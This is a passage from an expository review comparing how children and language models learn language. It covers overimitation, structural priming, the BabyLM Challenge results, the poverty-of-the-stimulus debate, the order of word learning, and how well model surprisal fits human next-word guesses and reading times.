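In the follow-up, the experimenter tried to remove any pressure on the child to please him. He announced that the study was over, gave the child a prize, and asked for help checking whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying fell on the Puzzle Box but not significantly on the other two objects. In another experiment, the adult warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them not to do it. The warning did not significantly reduce copying, but with so few children, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

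The children learned from the adult which changes to make to the objects, but chose their own movements for making them. One object contained a metal basket, which the adult turned by an awkward handle on top, although turning it served no purpose. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing him use that handle, 78% found an easier grip.

The mistaken-belief explanation still allows motive a large role. A child who wants the turtle and believes that the basket has to turn will turn the basket. Observation changes the child's belief, and wanting the turtle leads the child to act on it. Byrnes thinks people use what they learn from others in roughly this way.

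But mistaken beliefs cannot explain all overimitation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of children copied at least one unnecessary action with objects they already knew. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than did children who hadn't copied it, and copying increased with age. The children who copied seem to have known that the action was useless. They may have wanted to get on with the adult, or they may have thought that everyone ought to do it that way, which Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) call the normative account.

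Other results are hard to explain by social motives. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and were not interacting with the person they copied. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied unkind demonstrators as much as kind ones, and preferred the kind ones only after they knew of more than one solution. If children copied out of admiration, as in Byrnes's skateboarding example, kindness should probably have mattered from the start.

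After reviewing 54 studies, Hoehl and colleagues conclude that overimitation depends on the task, the actions and the setting, and that children may be trying to learn something, to bond with the person they are copying, or both. This flexibility fits Byrnes's view better than automatic copying does, but it doesn't strongly confirm his view, because he allows the desire to imitate to be unconscious. Even a habit of copying could come from earlier rewards, so it is hard to think of a case of childhood imitation that would clearly refute him.

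Another objection is that infants learn a great deal by observation without any evident reward, as in the experiments on word boundaries. Byrnes accepts that this happens but says his claim is only about imitation. The objection would be stronger if what people learn by listening affected what they say, whether or not they wanted to repeat it.

### Structural priming in people

English speakers can say "The girl gave the boy the ball" (a double object) or "The girl gave the ball to the boy" (a prepositional object). After hearing or reading one of these structures, people are more likely to use it in a sentence of their own. For example, a double object makes them more likely to say "The baker gave the lady the cake". This effect is called structural priming, and the earlier sentence is the prime and the later one the target. Psychologists have studied it since Kathryn Bock's experiments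 in the 1980s, and it occurs in comprehension as well as in speaking.

Priming occurs even when the two sentences share no words, though a shared verb or noun strengthens it. Repeating a small grammatical word such as "to" does not seem to matter. The effect grows with repeated exposure and tends to fade when other material comes between the prime and the target, according to *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021). Less common structures produce more priming than common ones, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect.

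In 2006 Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Bock offered an explanation based on prediction error. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) describes their idea that each sentence a person hears adjusts their expectations, and that a more surprising structure causes a larger adjustment. The conditioning formula given earlier shows why. Some studies suggest that speakers of American English use double objects about twice as often as prepositional ones, so suppose a listener expects them with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. With a learning rate of 0.1, hearing a double object raises its expected probability from 0.67 to 0.70, while hearing a prepositional object raises its expected probability from 0.33 to 0.40, about twice the gain. Priming in people is usually stronger for the prepositional object, as this predicts.

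If this theory is right, priming is the clearest human case of observation directly changing output. The listener makes a wrong prediction, updates it, and then speaks differently. Enjoying sounding like the people they talk to would not by itself explain why speakers are more affected by rarer structures.

In 2013, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that listeners predict speech using the system that produces their own. A listener would anticipate a speaker's next word partly by preparing to say it, and would need some way to avoid saying it aloud. Brass and Heyes describe similar preparation and restraint for hand movements. There is also some evidence of a shared route for repeating speech. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* cites experiments in which exciting the inferior frontal gyrus, an area at the front of the brain, with magnetic stimulation improved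 vocal imitation, while inhibiting it impaired imitation. These experiments do not show that listeners use the area to predict speech.

### Structural priming in language models

Researchers measure priming in a language model by comparing the probability it gives to the same target after two different primes. For a target T with structure X, a prime P with the same structure and a prime P′ with the alternative one, the effect is

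priming effect = log p(T | P) − log p(T | P′)

With logarithms to base 2, the score is the number of bits by which the matching prime reduces the target's surprisal, so a score of 1 would mean that the prime made the target twice as probable. Studies of people usually count how often speakers choose each structure, so effect sizes in people and models are not directly comparable.

Jumelet and colleagues used this measure on base and post-trained models, ranging from GPT-2 large, released in 2019 with 774 million weights, to several with about 7 billion. The main test used 15,000 pairs of sentences in which the prime and target shared no words. Only 26 to 38% of the items showed priming in both directions. In most of the others, a preference for one structure outweighed the effect of the prime. The newer, larger models were more lopsided than GPT-2. All the models favoured the double object,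 whereas priming in people is usually positive for both structures and stronger for the prepositional one.

Part of the imbalance comes from the way the score is calculated. The targets "The baker gave the lady the cake" and "The baker gave the cake to the lady" begin with the same four words. If a double-object prime makes those words more probable, it raises the score for one target and lowers the score for the other by the same amount. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the two targets diverge, the imbalance was smaller but remained, and the correlation between the two scores for one model went from −0.76 to −0.52.

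The models did show an inverse frequency effect. For both structures, primes that a model rated less probable produced more priming. Likewise, a verb that a model preferred with a prepositional object produced more priming when it appeared with a double object. This may also explain the reversed imbalance. Unlike speakers of American English, the models preferred the prepositional object for most verbs, so the double object was the less expected structure. Reversing the probabilities in the worked example above would reverse the result. Jumelet and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and all the factors they examined together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

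Repeating a preposition or an article between prime and target greatly strengthened priming in the models, but repeating a preposition makes little difference to people. The models may therefore be responding largely to particular words that accompany a structure. Shared words cannot explain all of the priming, though, because some remained when the sentences had no words in common, and Michaelov and colleagues (2023) found priming in models even when prime and target were in different languages.

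Models and people could show similar frequency effects without learning alike. In the theory of Chang, Dell and Bock, a surprising sentence changes what the listener has learned. In the tests by Jumelet and colleagues, the weights stayed fixed and the prime was only part of the context, so no error-driven learning took place during the test. The models may instead have picked up the pattern from their training text. Priming affects human writers too, so their sentences show its effects, including the stronger effects of rare structures, and a model that predicts human text well should reproduce them. Some earlier studies come closer to the theory because they changed the weights, by training a model further on a few sentences of one structure before measuring its response to related sentences.

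Priming therefore weakens Byrnes's claim that nothing in the human brain turns observation directly into behaviour. The exception is narrow, because a prime influences how people phrase something they were going to say anyway. After hearing Bob's strange remark, Alice may be slightly more likely to use its grammar when she asks him what he means, but that is far from repeating the remark.

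## Training models on the amount and kind of language a child receives

The models in the priming experiments were trained on far more text than any person could take in, and their similarity to human speakers might depend on that extra text. Researchers who train a model from scratch can choose the amount and kind of text, so they can test what a learner with no built-in grammar can learn from the language a child receives.

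### How much language a child hears

A typical English-speaking child has heard at most 100 million words by the age of 12, or about 22,800 a day, according to Oh and Linzen in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. They put the training data for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion words, which is 150,000 times as many. However, developers usually count training data in tokens, with roughly 1.3 tokens to an English word. If the 15 trillion are tokens, the ratio is nearer 115,000.

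The number of words children hear is also uncertain. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects three estimates of the total by age five, which together range from 6 to 60 million words, or about 3,300 to 33,000 a day.

Counting words leaves out much of what a child learns from. Speech has intonation, and people who talk to a child point and look at things. The child also touches things, talks and gets answers. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight, at least, is not essential. Evolution has also shaped the brain a child starts with, whereas a model's weights start random, so part of a model's training may make up for what evolution did for the child. The model's task is easier in one respect, because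 its text has spaces between the words, while the infants in the experiments on word boundaries had to find the words in a stream of sound.

### The BabyLM Challenge

In January 2023, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues invited researchers to compete at training language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words (*Call for Papers*, 2023). The contest, called the BabyLM Challenge, has run every year since. The organisers supply a corpus, but since 2024 entrants have been able to use their own. The 100-million-word corpus for 2024 included 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English. Most of the rest was adult conversation.

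The corpus only loosely matches the language a real child receives. Its CHILDES transcripts include what the children themselves said. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the corpus also contained more hateful and toxic sentences than the text used for some larger models, so the organisers cleaned it for 2026.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "The cats near the door sleep" and "The cats near the door sleeps". A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, which means the lower total surprisal:

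Σ surprisal (correct sentence) < Σ surprisal (incorrect sentence)

Guessing would score 50%. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 89% of the time, and the pooled judgments of 20 people match it 96% of the time.

GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2024. Its design combines two kinds of training. A GPT-style model predicts the next token from the text before it, while a BERT-style model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT does both, and its developers got good results with seven parts of filling in to one part of next-token prediction. It scored 81.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million. These scores look closer to perfect than they are, because half of all guesses are right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

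score = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × score − 1

By this rough measure, GPT-BERT scored 62% after training on 10 million words and 72% after 100 million, compared with 77% for an individual person.

The model learned much less about the world. It scored 54.6% and 58.4% on EWoK, a test of common-sense knowledge that also offers two choices, and most other entries scored near 50%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain this knowledge, or that current designs learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people.

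GPT-BERT's high scores are weaker evidence about how children learn than they appear. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), its developers mixed the official corpus with other text, so only about 19% of its training data was transcribed speech and 10% was speech to children. Filling in hidden words, which GPT-BERT was trained to do, is also an unrealistic model of listening, because listeners hear words in order. Among models that only predict the next token, the best BLiMP score that Bazin and colleagues found for 100 million words was 75%, from a GPT-2 model, which is the score expected from knowing half the answers and guessing between two options on the rest.

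Another problem is that models can train on the same text many times. One strong entry in 2024 went over its training text 72 times, and entries that used more computation generally scored higher. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers assume a lot about how children learn and give no evidence for it. Since 2025 the rules have limited training to about ten passes, which on the larger track comes to a billion words, still ten times what a 12-year-old has heard.

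Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report the results under the new limit. The 2025 edition also added a human-likeness score, based on correlations with people's behaviour: how long readers spend on each word, the order in which children learn words, and how people inflect invented words (whether the past tense of "veed" should be "veeded", "ved" or "vode"). The score for language tasks averages results on tests of grammar, comprehension and knowledge. A perfect score on either measure is 100, and human-likeness can be negative. The rows for GPT-BERT show the version with the best overall average on each track.

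| Training data | Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | GPT-BERT, retrained by the organisers | 56.1 | 18.7 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay, winner on language tasks | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 million words | MoEP, winner on human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| 100 million words | GPT-2, trained by the organisers | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| 100 million words | GPT-BERT, retrained by the organisers | 62.7 | 24.2 |
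| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion, winner on language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 million words | CLASS-IT, winner on human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 million words and a teacher model | BLM, winner on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 100 million words and images | BitMar, the only entry | 49.0 | −9.3 |

On the 100-million-word track, no entry matched the previous year's winner. The two winners on the smaller track each beat that model, but on only one measure. AMLM-Hard-Decay focuses training on the words that are hardest for the model to predict, which improved its results on the language tasks but apparently not its human-likeness. MoEP's high human-likeness score comes largely from the test on the order of word learning. A model can therefore improve at either language tasks or human-likeness without improving at the other.

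The most popular idea in all three editions was to give models easy text first and harder text later, because parents use simpler sentences with younger children. In 2024, entries that did this scored an average of 3.6 points lower than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Since then, orderings that people worked out in advance have brought no consistent gain. Changing the training task, the network or the choice of text has helped.

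### Adding pictures and conversation

No team that entered a model trained on images and text in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' baseline models, although pictures should help a model if children learn efficiently because they see what people are talking about. In 2024 the organisers offered a 100-million-word corpus in which half the words described images, and three teams entered. The only entry in 2025 did even worse, scoring 26.7 on the tests that involved images, against 49.7 for the best baseline.

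This is weak evidence that sight does not matter. Photographs with captions are a poor substitute for watching a parent hand over a cup while naming it. Few teams took part, and the rules required them to work from image data that another network had already processed. A paper from the 2025 workshop reported models that did beat the organisers' models on images, and argued that the rules had held entrants back.

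The 2025 edition also let models learn from a teacher, a larger model trained on far more text. In the organisers' own version, the student continued a passage and the teacher rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the corrected text and learned to favour it over its own. Few children are taught this way, since parents rarely correct their grammar. The winner, BLM, used feedback closer to praise. The student finished a story, and the teacher graded it for readability, coherence and creativity, with the grades serving as rewards.

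BLM scored 54.4 on language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 trained only on the corpus, though BLM was slightly more human-like. Conversation with a teacher has not yet made up for a shortage of text. The teacher also complicates the matter, because its judgments come from training on far more language than the student's word limit allows.

Gul and colleagues cite these results and the small number of entries as reasons for closing both tracks in 2026. Entrants may still use images or a teacher, but their models now compete directly with those trained on text alone. A new track combines English, Dutch and Chinese, with text from *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-appropriate material in 45 languages. A separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams. The results of the main challenge are due at a workshop in Budapest at the end of October 2026.

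### Whether children's input is too poor to explain grammar

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out the grammar of their language from what they hear. Many possible grammars fit the sentences a child encounters, yet children reliably settle on the same one. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with knowledge that rules out most of the others. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

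The standard example is the yes/no question. To turn "The man will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A child could take the rule to be "move the first auxiliary verb" or "move the auxiliary of the main clause", since both give the correct question here. The rules give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", while the correct question is "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children use the correct rule consistently from about age four and a half.

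Examples that make up less than 0.1% of the sentences a child hears could still number in the thousands. If those sentences average five words, 30 million words contain 6 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 6,000. For other rules, there seem to be no examples at all. English speakers can shorten "When do you want to laugh?" to "When do you wanna laugh?", but not "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" Nobody tells children this, yet by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do.

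Chomsky argued that the language children hear is not enough for them to learn grammar without innate knowledge. Only models trained on input similar to a child's can test this argument. Some psychologists and philosophers think large language models have already refuted it, because they master most of English grammar with no rules built in, but those models are trained on billions or trillions of words.

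Researchers can also control which sentences the model sees. Sentences that follow a rule are direct evidence for it, and related sentences from which a learner might infer the rule are indirect evidence. If a model still learns a construction after researchers remove every example of it from the training text, the indirect evidence must have been enough. Recent work by Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, among others, suggests that indirect evidence is richer than linguists had supposed.

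Yang and colleagues combined these approaches. They built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words and varied how much direct evidence the text contained. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of every set except the largest. They tested several kinds of model on four rules that linguists cite in support of Chomsky's argument, including the two above. Neural networks did better than chance after only 10 million words. But they improved more slowly than children do as the input grew, and neither the amount of text nor the amount of direct evidence accounted for the gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate grammar is not the only possible way to learn such rules, but that learning them as efficiently as a child does requires some predisposition that their models lacked.

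Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical of the same results. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on the four rules together, which by the formula above is equivalent to answering 30% correctly and guessing the rest. On yes/no questions it hardly beat chance, regardless of the size or content of the training text. Models that other researchers trained on 9.6 million words of CHILDES also did not favour the correct rule for questions. Some studies found that five-year-olds have adult-level grammar after about 50 million words, so Bazin and colleagues set the standard for models at roughly 90%. They find that no model trained on 100million words or fewer reaches it consistently. In their view, the experiments neither refute nor support Chomsky.

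The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. Better-than-chance performance shows that the input contains some usable evidence for a rule, but it doesn't explain how children learn these rules reliably, which is the fact the argument starts from. The stricter standard of reliable learning therefore seems right, and the models do worst on the classic case of yes/no questions. But models with child-sized input do learn a good deal outside this dispute. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge had learned a wide range of constructions, including hard ones.

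The models' failures do not establish that children have an innate grammar, because models trained on transcripts also lack meaning, intonation and conversation, any of which might explain the failures. Some researchers have improved performance on yes/no questions by training for much longer or by giving the model information about sentence meaning, although most of these successes used artificial text. Building in grammar has not reliably fixed the failures. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of built-in bias, two of them specific to language, which improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the disputed rules. In the 2024 challenge, entries that built in linguistic assumptions scored 7.3 points lower on average than other entries.

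The tests are also open to dispute. They only require a model to rank two sentences, whereas people can judge a single sentence to be wrong. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends heavily on the sentence's meaning, and well-matched pairs can only partly cancel out this effect. Yang and colleagues warn that experiments on children use different methods, so children's percentage scores are not directly comparable with models' scores.

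GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from Wikipedia or from CHILDES, which contains transcribed speech to children. This speech helped in other comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern overall. Bazin and colleagues argue that realistic input should make a difference if these models learn as infants do, so the two must work differently. This inference is not very secure, because speech to children is scarce in some societies, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. Transcripts also omit the slow, exaggerated delivery that sets this speech apart. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a model learns about as much grammar from the words of this speech alone as from encyclopedia articles.

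### Prediction and correction in an artificial language

Next-token prediction is only one way to learn from sentences. Students of a second language are also told when they are wrong. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction with feedback, using an invented language small enough for adults to learn in a week.

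The language, Brocanto2, has 13 words for the pieces and moves of a board game. Verbs come last, and articles and adjectives follow their noun and agree with it in gender. For seven days, 102 native speakers of Mandarin listened to phrases and sentences while watching the matching piece or move on a screen. They judged whether each phrase or sentence was grammatical and then saw a tick or a cross. Half the items contained one error, and nobody explained the rules. On the first day the participants did the task in a brain scanner. On the last day they judged 144 new items without feedback.

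All the participants learned from feedback, and only the models' training varied. The team trained three small networks of about 15 million weights. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from feedback to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and the third did both. The prediction model produced sentences that were both new and grammatical 91% of the time, and the feedback model classified every test sentence correctly. The combined model reached 96% and 97% on the two tasks. Participants' accuracy peaked at 79% on the last day.

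The people had less practice than the feedback model, though. They made 288 judgments a day, or 2,016 in a week. The model went through about 230 items up to 200 times, for a total of up to about 46,000 presentations.

To compare the models with the brain recordings, the team measured how differently each system responded to the two items in every pair. A model resembles the brain if the pairs that produce very different activity in one also do so in the other. The prediction model matched the brain best, even though the participants' task was to judge sentences and learn from feedback. When the team retrained it from ten random starting points, the maps of where it matched the brain were similar, with an average correlation of about 0.86, compared with about 0.12 for the feedback model. A further model learned to judge sentences from rewards alone and reached 96% accuracy but did not significantly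 match the brain, so doing the task well was not enough to produce human-like activity.

The feedback model seemed more useful for explaining why some people learned better than others. Models fitted to each person predicted final test scores with a correlation of 0.27 when they used only participants' early judgments. Adding the brain activity that resembled the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity that resembled the prediction model brought no significant gain.

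Yang, Yu and colleagues conclude that prediction explains what learners have in common, while feedback explains how they differ. The evidence for the claim about feedback is weaker. The direct comparison between the two kinds of brain activity was only just significant (p = 0.047). A simpler statistical method, tested on participants whose data were not used to fit it, found the two kinds almost equally informative, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

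A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the models differed in their training text as well as their training task. The prediction model was trained only on grammatical sentences, while the feedback model was also trained on ungrammatical ones, which were labeled as errors. A control with twice as many grammatical sentences gave the same result for the prediction model, so the amount of text was probably not the cause. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of predicting from the effect of training only on grammatical sentences, and it does not show that the participants learned by predicting.

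### The order and speed of learning

A model and a child may acquire the same knowledge in different ways. In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared the order in which models and children learn words. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) describes the method. For children, researchers count a word as learned at the age when half of them are reported to know it on checklists that parents fill in. For models, Chang and Bergen tracked the word's surprisal during training and set a similar halfway mark between not knowing the word and mastering it.

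Models learn words largely in order of frequency, and the first words they learn include "on", "you" and "his". The loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, so a word that makes up 1% of the text counts for a thousand times as much as one that makes up 0.001%. Training therefore reduces the surprisal of common words first. Babies also hear "on" and "his" constantly, but they start with words for people and things that matter to them. Their first words include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum".

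The two measures test slightly different abilities. A parent notices when a baby reaches for the bottle on hearing "bottle", but could easily miss that the baby partly understands "on". A model only has to predict "on" in the right places, whether or not it understands what being on something is like. Still, the difference in order is large and consistent with the information available to each learner. MoEP's high score on this test suggests that the difference may also be partly adjustable.

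Other abilities develop unevenly. The 2025 BabyLM rules required teams to save their models at regular points in training, partly so that researchers could compare the models' development with children's. Scores on BLiMP rose steadily, but on past tenses of invented verbs, the models did not become more like people until they had seen 10 to 50 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of five. Charpentier and colleagues wonder whether the later improvement marks a change from memorising verbs to learning a general pattern.

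Children also learn from few examples. An educated adult's vocabulary must include many words they have met only occasionally. If a word makes up one in ten million of the words a child hears, the child will hear it at most ten times by age 12. At the same frequency, it would occur over a million times in Llama 3's training text.

Oh and Linzen report that large models can sometimes memorise a passage after only a handful of exposures, far fewer than a person would need, and can later reproduce long stretches word for word. People gradually forget what they have read, and large models do so much less. This also makes the models' predictions less like human readers' expectations, and models trained on less text predict reading times better. A child's advantage is therefore in getting general knowledge from a little language, since large models are already better at retaining the words themselves.

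Large models can also learn a new word in context, from a single mention in a prompt, but only after a great deal of training. Before the 2024 challenge, Mueller and colleagues tried prompting their own models to do comprehension tasks, with and without a few solved examples, and the models often did no better than chance. Charpentier and colleagues considered prompting without examples for the 2025 edition and concluded that so little training text does not produce reliable in-context learning. They cite research showing that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times what a child has heard by the age of 12. Instead of relying on prompting, the organisers had to train the entries further on several of the tests, which changed their weights.

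## Next-word guessing and reading times

A model and a person can learn language in different ways and still come to expect the same words. Psychologists mainly study what people expect by asking them to guess the next word or by measuring how long they take to read the word that actually comes next.

### Two measures of what readers expect

In the cloze task, which dates from 1953, people continue an unfinished sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give that word. In 2020, Jonathan Peelle and colleagues published answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least 100 answers each. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp".

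The task works well only for likely words. A word that one person in 1,000 would write has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 answers. Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably comparing two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. Cloze probabilities also combine answers from different people. If 30% of participants write "hive", everyone may have thought it 30% likely, or 30% may have been sure of it while nobody else thought of it.

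Reading times provide a measurement for every word, however unlikely. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the reader's eyes rest on each word. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that less expected words take longer to process. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) gives its usual form, in which time rises in a straight line with surprisal:

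reading time = a + b × surprisal

Strictly, the surprisal should come from the reader's own probabilities. Researchers can't observe those, so they use a language model's instead. When a word consists of several tokens, they add up its tokens' surprisals.

To test the theory, researchers fit a baseline regression that predicts reading times from simple properties such as word length and position in the sentence. They then add surprisal and calculate how much more probable the observed times become under the regression. The table gives an invented example with three words of equal length.

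| Surprisal (bits) | Observed time (ms) | Baseline prediction (ms) | Prediction with surprisal (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 300 | 280 |
| 5 | 296 | 300 | 300 |
| 9 | 322 | 300 | 320 |

The regression with surprisal uses a = 275 and b = 5. Its squared errors add up to 24, compared with 824 for the baseline. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 ms, the gain in log-likelihood is

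ΔLL = (824 − 24) / (2 × 20²) = 1

These are natural logarithms, so adding surprisal makes the observed times about 2.7 times as probable. In real studies, researchers add up such gains over hundreds of thousands of measurements, and a language model with a higher ΔLL counts as a better fit to human readers.

The overall scale of the surprisals doesn't affect the fit, because the regression estimates the slope b. A model that gave every word half as much surprisal would fit equally well with a slope of 10. A model fits worse only if its surprisals are wrong relative to one another.

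### Guessing contests between people and models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task that language models are trained on. Sixty participants worked through passages from web pages, guessing each token and then seeing the right one. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, got 56% right on the same material, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

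Guessing tokens puts people at a disadvantage, because people don't normally think in pieces of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. But this also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do. The gap may also be smaller for ordinary speech. In an earlier test by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, the pooled guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

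Accuracy takes account only of the top guess. A fuller measure is perplexity, or 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Measuring it in people is difficult because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 participants therefore saw two tokens at a time, the real next one and one that GPT-2 had generated, and rated how likely each was to be real. Such comparisons are enough to recover the probability h that a person gives to the real token y:

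h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

The sum runs over every possible token x, including y itself. If y had only two alternatives and a person thought each a quarter as likely as y, h(y) would be 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or 0.67. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens to which GPT-2 assigned high probability.

People again did worse than the smallest public version of GPT-2, but the exact figure is unreliable. Participants could choose only 11 ratings, from 1% to 99%, and a few overconfident mistakes greatly raise perplexity. Because the false tokens came from GPT-2, a participant who thought it wrote just like a person should have answered 50% every time, whatever they expected to come next. The researchers designed a scoring rule to remove this incentive, but some participants found it hard to understand. The sampling, however, tends to make any predictor's perplexity look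 too low. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is high. They reject an earlier estimate of about 12, which would have put people ahead of GPT-3, because it came from extrapolating ratings of how human various sentences sounded.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may beat people at guessing the next word because they store more general knowledge. A model can also predict better than people but write worse, as GPT-2 did, because a writer needs only one good continuation, not the right probability for every possible one.

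A model could predict text better than people and still rank the possible words much as they do. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared the answers collected by Peelle and colleagues with the predictions of seven Pythia models, which all trained on the same text and range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately. For the bee sentence, the top five predictions of the model with 160 million weights included "new" and "pest", while those of the largest model included "colony" and what was probably the beginning of "wasp".

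Even the largest model's probabilities correlated only at about 0.49 with people's, and they were too low for popular answers. The model gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of participants wrote. Excluding words that no participant wrote did not remove the shortfall.

Smaller models seem to rely more on short sequences of words. The predictions of the model with 70 million weights had a correlation of 0.57 with those of a program that only counts sequences of up to five words, compared with 0.44 for the largest model and 0.18 for people's answers. Jacobs and Grobol also conclude that larger models match people better in meaning, but one of their two measures hardly supports this. That measure is the overlap between a word's close neighbours in meaning among a model's answers and among people's. It rose only from 48.7% for the model with 70 million weights to 49.8%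 for the one with 2.8 billion.

### The effect of predictability on reading

The review *Prediction in reading* uses a numerical example to contrast two accounts of how a word's probability affects its reading time. One word has a probability of 0.05 in one context and 0.1 in another, and a second word has probabilities of 0.5 and 1. If reading time falls linearly as probability rises, the second word's reading time should drop ten times as much as the first's. If reading time depends on the logarithm of probability, as surprisal theory holds, both should drop by the same amount, because each doubling of probability lowers surprisal by one bit.

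The shape of the curve relating a word's predictability to its reading time can help show what readers are doing. According to Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, the curve would be a straight line if readers processed likely words in advance, and logarithmic or even steeper if they spent the time working out which interpretation of the sentence is probable. They analysed several kinds of reading data with a method that can fit curves of any shape, and the results supported a logarithmic curve.

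Most earlier evidence came from native speakers reading English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found the same relationship in eleven languages from five families. They also found that reading times depend on contextual entropy, the average surprisal to expect before the next word appears:

H = Σ p(w) × surprisal(w)

The phrase in the first section continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, so its next-word entropy H is 0.88 bits, whichever word follows. Entropy therefore reflects how uncertain readers should be before they see the next word, and its effect on reading times is better evidence of anticipation than an effect of surprisal alone.

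If reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, it should differ even among very unlikely words. A word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has 6.6 more bits of surprisal than one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. At a hypothetical rate of 5 ms per bit, it would take 33 ms longer to read, although almost nobody would write either word in a cloze task. Readers who predicted only one word and checked whether it appeared would not show this difference. The shape of the relationship is still unsettled. Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg reported in 2021 that the effect is linear in probability, and a year later Jakub Szewczyk and Kara Federmeier argued for a mixture of linear and logarithmic effects.

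### Better predictors and worse fits

Until about 2021, studies consistently found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisals fitted reading times. This made sense if people are good predictors too. The pattern then began to reverse with larger models.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights, on two collections of English reading data. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace, and in the Dundee Corpus, ten people read 67 newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. Within each family, each increase in model size made the fit to reading times worse.

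The errors were concentrated in names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so the word's surprisal is close to zero and the regression predicts too short a reading time. For the groups of nouns and adjectives with the largest errors, surprisal was typically over 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest, a bigger drop than in the text as a whole. The regression partly compensates with a steeper slope, but this makes its predictions too long for words such as "could" and "and", whose surprisal differs less between models.

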